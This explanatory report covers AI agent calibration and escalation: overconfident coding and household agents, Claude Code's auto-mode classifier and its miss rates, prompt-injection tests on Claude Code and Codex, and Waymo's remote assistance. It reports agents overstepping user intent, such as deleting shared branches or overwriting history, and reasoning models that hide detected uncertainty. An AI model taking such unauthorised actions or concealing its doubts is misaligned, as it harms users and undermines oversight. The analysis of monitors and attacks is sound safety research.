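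All the agents became more overconfident as their runs went on. On household tasks, Qwen's stated chance of success was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. An average over the whole run hides much of this, because the errors partly cancel.

In the simulator, the first error came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and both models stated about 85% confidence in that step. A rule that escalated every step below 80% confidence would have missed the typical first error. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, but it had used so many steps that no more than about one in ten succeeded. A rule based on the step count would have escalated too late to help.

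After the researchers recalibrated Llama's forecasts to match past results, the calibration error was below 0.001, but the forecasts had become nearly identical for every run. This made them as useless for deciding when to escalate as the flat scores in the first section's table.

The results for software are similar. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and then had another agent built on the same model review the code. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers gave the code a 73% chance of working on average, but 35% of it worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Discrimination was between 0.51 and 0.58.

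Kaddour and colleagues describe how an operator might use such reviews to accept high-scoring code automatically and send the rest to people. A threshold of 70% would have let through 72% of the failed code. Telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs reduced that to 45%, at about twice the cost. The reviewers could read the code but not run it, so a system that also runs tests would probably do better.

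A small study posted on a web forum also found that the value of stated confidence depends on the kind of work. It covered 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) on one software benchmark and three question-answering benchmarks. Confidence was a useful guide to the models' errors in question answering but was of little value on the software benchmark. The author considers this contrast more reliable than the exact figures.

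### How training shapes abstention

Part of the overconfidence may come from the way developers grade their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure, so developers who train for high scores will get models that guess.

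Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks score abstention, because adding a few tests for made-up answers would leave the incentive to guess in place. Suppose a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three, and abstaining scored zero. Guessing would then raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% confident. The cost rule gives the same threshold when an error costs four times as much as a review, so a grading scheme can teach a model an escalation threshold.

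Training for step-by-step reasoning seems to have made abstention rarer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the owner hasn't mentioned. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Larger models abstained barely more often than small ones, though a carefully written instruction helped. Reasoning training cut abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields it was meant to improve. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a firm answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not report this in their answers.

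These findings are consistent with the results for Qwen3.5-9B, which acted without escalating more often when it reasoned for longer without information about the costs. They also suggest that this is partly a training problem, because a model that already represents its uncertainty can learn to report it.

Shopify's commercial assistant for online merchants uses a coordinating model to pass each question to a smaller specialist model. The specialists tended to answer questions they couldn't handle, so Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, trained them to abstain and give a reason: the question was ambiguous, information was missing, the specialist lacked the necessary function, or the question belonged to another specialist. The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%, judged mostly by another language model. A justified abstention counted as correct, and 476 of the 4,000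 test questions called for one, so better abstention could account for most of the gain.

The specialist's abstention goes to the coordinating model, which can ask the merchant for details or try another specialist, so no Shopify employee has to look at it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which a small model hands a task to a stronger one partway through. It shows mathematically that the better calibrated the small model's estimate of success is, the lower the limit on the extra cost of poor hand-offs, and it identifies confident mistakes as the main weakness. An operator has good reason to try a stronger model first when it costs far less than a person, so a model that abstains more often may create more work for other models without creating any for human reviewers.

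### Too much confidence and too little

Overconfidence and underconfidence both cost money. Suppose again that a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, so the right threshold is 98%. One agent is right in 90% of 1,000 cases but estimates its accuracy at 99%. It acts alone and makes 100 errors, which cost $10,000, whereas reviewing every case would have cost $2,000. Another agent is right in 99% of 1,000 cases but estimates its accuracy at 90%. It escalates all of them, which costs $2,000 and prevents ten errors that would have cost $1,000.

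Developers therefore have commercial reasons to correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that constant escalation would save no human labour, and correcting underconfidence removes checks that cost more than they save. Where an agent already runs alone, correcting its overconfidence restores checks, as the rival view predicts. But the same correction can also remove checks, by persuading a cautious operator to let the agent run alone for the first time.

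The experiments can't show which effect is larger in practice, because none of them escalated cases to a person. *Act or Escalate?* gives the cost of a review as a number in the prompt and assumes in its analysis that the reviewer is always right. On the 1,886 questions in *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini scored about 19 percentage points higher than people without special training, so escalating its uncertain cases to such people might not help. Real agents also have more than two options, and the harm their errors cause varies and is often unknown.

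A benchmark's definition of success may also be too generous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to judge code that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected much of it, although the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Confidence calibrated to the tests would overstate how often the code was good enough to use.

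Researchers can detect every error an agent makes in a laboratory because they have the right answers, which an operator usually lacks. The operator sees the cost of an underconfident agent in its monthly wage bill, but it learns of an overconfident agent's mistakes only if somebody finds them. Operators will therefore probably notice and correct underconfidence first, which reduces the number of human checks even if developers work equally hard on both problems.

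## Coding agents that replace approval prompts with a classifier

Programmers notice when a coding agent asks unnecessary questions, because it waits for their answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before every file edit and every command it ran on the user's computer. During 2026, Anthropic gave most of these decisions to a second AI model. Anthropic also measured how well people had made them, so there are figures for both human approval and the model.

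### From approving every action to auto mode

Under the old default, users could not start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Some therefore turned off the approval prompts with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as a middle path between these two settings. It began as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, who had to switch it on, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments.

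In June, Anthropic (2026) added auto mode as an option for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most paid plans, as Anthropic had announced a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Large companies on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. According to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026), that exception ended in late September with version 2.1.283, which starts terminal and code-editor sessions in auto mode on every plan and provider. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, although its published safety figures cover only Claude Code.

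Two smaller changes affected what happens when nobody is there to answer. Alders's *Claude Code* (2026) describes a 1 July release that let the agent continue if its user hadn't answered a question within 60 seconds. An agent can act on its own uncertainty by asking the user a question, but with a timer, an unanswered question only delays the agent briefly. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists questions to the user among the things that no mode approves automatically. The other change was released on 4 December. According to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026), an unattended run now ends with an error if auto mode can't check an action, though a setting restores the old behaviour.

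Users can still choose to approve actions themselves. Anthropic recommends this manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

### How the gate works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes three groups of agent actions. Tools that only read or search need no check. Edits to files inside the project also need none, because a person can inspect and undo them through version control. Most other actions, such as running a command, fetching a web page or changing files outside the project, go to the classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one before it happens. Users can exempt narrow kinds of command, but auto mode ignores exemptions broad enough to let any code run, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the classifier.

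The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. They also don't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

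When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to the user, or stops if the run is unattended.

The classifier assesses what an action could do and whether the user authorised it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in the code), and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier would block this because deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. It doesn't consider the agent's confidence, so it would block the deletion even if the agent were certain. The agent can also write code into the project without any check when it is unsure whether the code works.

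The classifier that replaced human approval works somewhat like the Guardian in CORA, the phone agent described earlier, which scores the risk of each action. It does not estimate uncertainty about the agent's answers, as language models do when they state their confidence. Judging the quality of the code depends on tests and on a person reading the finished change.

Auto mode also differs from ordinary selective prediction in where the doubtful cases go. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an earlier prototype built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. A small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the rest, which were sensitive, to a person on Slack. Zhou shelved the prototype when auto mode came out. In auto mode, a blocked action usually goes back to the agent, and a person hears of it only if blocks accumulate or the agent decides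 to ask.

### The first test

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 simulated attempts to send private data outside the company.

| Result | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
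| Simulated data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces interruptions but misses more overreaching actions. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is an overreach, so that 10,000 actions contain ten. The fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions. Adding the second stage would cut that to 40, but it would also let through about one more of the ten overreaching actions.

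Most of those 850 blocks would only make the agent retry, without involving the user. But they count towards the limit of 20 blocks that brings the user back in. At a block rate of 8.5%, a session with only harmless actions would reach the limit after about 235 of them, and at 0.4% after about 5,000. Adding a second stage therefore changes how long the agent can run alone, much as changing an escalation threshold does.

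The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) without mentioning that this could mean overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

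The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode is now the default inside Anthropic too, so employees see fewer actions to refuse, and Anthropic loses labels in the way described in the section on automated raters. It can still look for harm in finished sessions, as it later did, but this finds only harm that leaves a visible trace.

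In March Anthropic said auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had switched off all checks. It called the change "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action, and said auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic later reduced the classifier's misses on at least one kind of test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic some that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were harsher than normal use, so the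 rate for ordinary work could be quite different.

Anthropic also restored a human checkpoint for sending code or secrets to an outside party, where errors are rare but serious. The classifier no longer judges whether the user has consented to this. Auto mode should now never approve it, even if the user asks, so users who want to do it have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Were people reading the prompts?

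By August, Anthropic had changed the comparison and was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Average users approved 97% of prompts, up from 93% in March. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them after seeing too many.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything. Anthropic's other comparison is slightly stronger evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People do push back when requests are less frequent and involve a decision worth making, although they often reject a plan just because they want a different approach.

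The direct evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing dangerous.) The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures for the overlap give the full breakdown:

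| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

As the bottom right cell shows, requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which is lower than their overall rate, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

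Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. That decline fits the research on vigilance described earlier, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the poor result, since testers who had seen few prompts already missed about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have already had the habit of approving prompts, not understood the commands, or not cared.

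The last possibility is the experiment's biggest weakness, because the testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, where a deleted database would not have affected them. A programmer with access to their employer's live systems has more reason to read the approval prompts. The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch, because it compares each action with the user's request, and a planted command probably matches nothing the user asked for. The classifier has a harder time when the agent gets from a vague request to a harmful action by plausible steps, and it missed 17% of those cases in March.

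Anthropic designed the study, published the result and sells the product. Even so, the gap is so wide that these problems would have to be severe to reverse it for typical users. If real programmers caught four times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 54%. The result is much weaker evidence about the careful minority whom Anthropic had in mind in March.

Willison (2026), an independent programmer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. Willison also points out that the classifier would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

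### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for fully reversible actions such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database counted as 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

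These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm overall. The comparison is fair only if the safety systems flag sessions in both modes for the same reasons. If sessions with several blocked actions are more likely to be flagged, for example, the auto mode group would include many sessions in which the classifier had already prevented the harm, which would lower its percentage.

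Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, according to Vorwerck's article, which Anthropic published to promote auto mode. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can reach severity 7, and they could show more serious harm even if both checks were equally good. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because less severe harm can happen in any kind of work. A trial that randomly assigned users to a mode would settle the question.

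### Who had already stopped reviewing

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before auto mode became the default. According to Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

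Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents found the same trend before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The study covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was using the agent several times a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust it from the start, so experience may explain only part of the difference.

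This is good evidence for the rival view that people remove checks whether or not they have a reliable signal. These users stopped approving actions because it was tedious or because the agent had done well so far. They had no classifier, so switching to auto mode adds a check for them.

The new default didn't reach these users automatically, though, because Anthropic left existing settings alone. People who had chosen another default got at most a one-time suggestion to switch. The new default automatically applied only to users who had never changed the setting, most of whom were presumably still approving actions by hand.

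If 100 dangerous commands were spread evenly over all sessions, 25 would fall in sessions without checks and 75 in sessions with manual approval. Reviewers who caught commands at the testers' rate would stop ten. If only the manual sessions moved to auto mode and the classifier performed as it did in the experiment, it would stop 67. If all sessions moved, it would stop 89. But very careful reviewers who caught 95% of the 75 commands would stop 71. Moving only their sessions to auto mode would then reduce the total to 67, while moving all sessions would still raise it to 89. Whether the new default improves safety therefore depends on how carefully the remaining reviewers were working and how many people who used no checks accept it.

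The February study also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The agent would then no longer wait for human approval before each step, even if the user is still paying attention.

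Interruptions are a limited substitute for approval. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have done that. An interruption also requires somebody to be watching, and can come too late to stop a deletion that takes a second. Experienced users may be attempting harder work that needs more guidance.

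The study found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It separately found that Claude stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic takes the first result as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments. An agent that asked at random points would also ask more often on longer tasks.

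Questions of this kind continue in auto mode because the agent starts them itself. In the February study, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A classifier can replace the stops for approval or confirmation.

Human involvement was also lowest on the hardest tasks. In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, as judged by Claude from the records. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate a run of 1,000 actions would include eight.

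### What the operator gains

Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. Among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25% more pull requests, by Anthropic's count. The keenest users of coding agents probably both switch first and produce more, which may explain part of that difference. Pull request counts also don't measure the quality of the code.

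Customers use the extra time to run agents unattended. Zhou started one at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests to review. Adobe has agents build and check pages for its website, and its engineers read the finished changes. At both companies a person still reads the result before it takes effect, but nobody sees the commands the agent runs before then, and some of the worst harms, such as leaked data or a deleted database, happen while it runs them.

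Anthropic sets the default threshold by writing the fixed part of the classifier's instructions. Customers can adjust it by naming the systems they trust and adding their own rules. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous deletions. When the classifier makes a mistake, customers or third parties bear most of the loss, while Anthropic mainly risks its reputation. Kunsman said the person at the keyboard is still ultimately responsible for what happens.

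Under the cost rule, an operator in Anthropic's position would be expected to set a lower threshold than its customers would choose. Reputation is a reason to set a higher one, since one widely reported disaster could cost a developer a lot of business. A customer with valuable systems has reason to test the default rather than assume it is suitable. Gusto found at least one blocked action in roughly 10% of its session records since mid-May. This shows that the classifier intervenes, but Gusto would have to check a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed to learn what it misses.

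### Similar modes in Cursor and Codex

Other makers of coding agents have adopted the same design. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a mode called Auto-review, which is the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for it as Anthropic does, that people stop reading prompts when they see too many. Cursor's classifier can open project files before it decides, so it can read a script before allowing the agent to run it. Anthropic's classifier uses the user's messages, the agent's commands and some added facts about the project, such as whether its code repository is public.

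Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from internal sessions, plus invented cases of serious misbehaviour, and ran cases repeatedly to find inconsistent decisions. They report how often the classifier interrupts people but not how many dangerous actions it misses, so readers can't tell whether it interrupts rarely because it is accurate or because it allows too much.

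OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode, which is comparable to bypassing permissions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to try to take control of the agent. The company ran each of 72 scenarios ten times.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
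|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, permissions bypassed | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude figures cover several recent models, and the Codex figures cover GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost no attack on Claude succeeded even with the checks off, so the result reflects the models' own resistance much more than the classifier. Checks by a second model made a large difference only in Codex, where they stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

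Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the attempts were independent, dividing three by 720 would give an upper limit of about 0.4% on the true success rate. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario resemble each other. If only the scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4%. The attacks' designers had refined them against an older Claude model, and the test left out the protections in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the Codex figures may already have been out of date.

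Willison responds to the remaining risk by running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Aleinikov recommends auto mode for most work, combined with fixed rules and a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what the agent's commands can reach. A sandbox can contain the damage from a dangerous command that a classifier or a tired reviewer fails to recognise. However, it takes effort to set up, and Anthropic notes that any task needing network access weakens the isolation.

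## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for confirmation

A robotaxi waiting for an answer from remote staff may be stopped in the middle of an intersection, whereas a coding agent's unanswered question delays a piece of work. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American robotaxi market, has its cars ask remote staff questions when a situation is ambiguous. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo announced changes that would make the cars ask less often.

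### How a car asks for help

Waymo's software drives the car. When it encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to a pool of remote workers, and one trained for that kind of request answers, usually within seconds. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the answer is advice that the car can use or reject, and nobody continuously watches a particular car.

In remote driving, a person controls the steering and brakes from a distance. Seven companies described their positions on this in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote staff can only advise its driverless trucks, and that a truck that gets no reply carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff can take control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo wrote that it has never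 used remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but staff have used it only in training.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, thinks this distinction matters little. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote helper are safe together.

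A request for help is only partly an uncertainty estimate. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that a car may ask for more context even when it can confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a worker answers. However, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that at dark traffic lights its cars waited until a worker had dealt with the request. These requests were therefore a human checkpoint, although the car's software could still refuse the worker's advice.

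In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The cars made 400,000 trips a week, so even workers who were never idle could spend less than 1.8 minutes on each trip on average. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars and should reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, but gives no new figure for staff. If 70 workers were still on duty, each would now serve about 60 cars. Keeping the February ratio would take about 100 workers today and 187 for a fleet of 8,000.

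### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Lights began to fail around noon, and by Waymo's account the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., these requests rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

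City officials gave a different account of the afternoon. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March that problems with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Her department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic jams, so some stops were unrelated to the dark traffic lights. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters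 on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo did not say at how many of these the cars first asked remote staff for confirmation, so the escalation rate is not public.

A small remote staff can cope on most days and still fail during a blackout. Suppose, as an invented example, that each request takes a worker 30 seconds, so 70 workers can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, at different times, they send 50 requests a minute and most workers are free. Now suppose 400 of those cars are in a blackout, and each reaches a dark traffic light and asks for confirmation after every two minutes of driving. The workers can't keep up, and each of those cars waits about two minutes at every dark light.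 Cars in other cities wait too, because they share the same workers. The queue would nearly disappear if the cars in the blackout asked half as often, and it would disappear if the company had twice as many workers.

Outside experts mostly blamed Waymo's planning. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", saying Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service sooner. He also called it "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the event showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

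Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which workers answered would have mattered. Smith also thinks a car's level of automation depends on what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place, it fits the industry's definition of level 4, which needs no human driver to fall back on. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3, a lower grade, arguably applies.

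### Asking less often

A few days after the power cut, Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". It said it was now "refining them to match our current scale", and that an update would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". By the end of January, Waymo could mark an area as blacked out, giving cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. It had also added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dead traffic lights.

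These statements show that escalation fell, but the escalation threshold may not have changed. Information about a power cut gives a car better evidence that a dark-looking light is dead. Suppose that one light in 1,000 is dead on an ordinary day and half are dead in a blackout. Suppose also that the car always identifies a dead light correctly but misclassifies one working light in 10,000 as dead.

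| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Lights passed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dead lights | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Working lights that look dead | About 100 | 50 |
| Chance that a dead-looking light is dead | 91% | 99.99% |

With a threshold of 98%, the car would ask about every dead-looking light on an ordinary day and about none in the blackout. It asks less at the same threshold because its estimate has improved. But the car also has to judge whether other drivers will stop and take turns, and knowing about the power cut doesn't help much with that. "More decisively" could also mean that cars now enter the intersection with less confidence that the way is clear.

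There is good evidence that Waymo was responding to cost and scale. It said it was fitting the checks to its current scale, and remote workers' time is limited, as reviewers' time is elsewhere. Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat 70 people oversee its 3000 vehicle fleet* quotes the newsletter Understanding AI as saying that such a small staff has big implications for Waymo's commercial viability. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen materially, that it expects this to continue, and that staffing will change accordingly. At the March hearing, its representatives would not say when they would add enough capacity to respond faster. A company can also relieve the queue during a surge without changing what its cars ask about. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will bring in more of them or reduce the number of available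 cars.

The checks may also have been unnecessary. The cars were already programmed to handle dark traffic lights, and they got through thousands of them. A precaution that made sense for a few cars in early service can become a hazard when hundreds of cars stop for it at once. Whether the checks were needed depends on how often a worker's answer at a dark light changed what the car was going to do. If workers told cars to hold back at one light in 10,000, the checks were unnecessary, but at one in 50 they were preventing dangerous mistakes. Markey asked Waymo for the equivalent figure for all requests, and Waymo declined to give it.

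Even without that figure, the case for asking less in a blackout is strong. Under the cost rule, an operator should escalate less when each review becomes a greater burden, and that evening the burden included a blocked road. Most of it fell on other people, such as whoever was waiting for the ambulance, which gives an operator less reason to keep the queue short by any method, including hiring. So even if the cars should have asked less, 70 workers may still have been too few.

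Robotaxis continued to get stuck in 2026. On 4 July, dozens of Waymos were stranded in traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Two weeks later, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders. In November, several Waymos stalled in flooded streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). None of these events was a blackout, so they don't test the change to the checks at dark traffic lights.

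### The school bus in Austin

Three weeks after the power cut, a Waymo car sent a query to remote staff, quickly received a wrong answer, and as a result illegally passed a school bus that was loading students. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate companies.

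At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did, and there were no crashes.

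The car had detected a doubtful case, stopped, and escalated it, as a selective system should. It would have obeyed the law if it had kept waiting. Investigators have not yet established why the worker was wrong. The worker may have been hasty, had an unclear picture, or experienced something like the approval fatigue of people who supervise coding agents. Waymo measures its remote workers on correctness and handling time.

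Markey's office treats the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That assurance may be sound when the car can check the advice itself. If a worker suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. But the ability to refuse advice offers the least protection when the car most needs help. In Austin, the car asked a worker a factual question because it was unsure of the answer, so it probably had little basis for rejecting the worker's reply.

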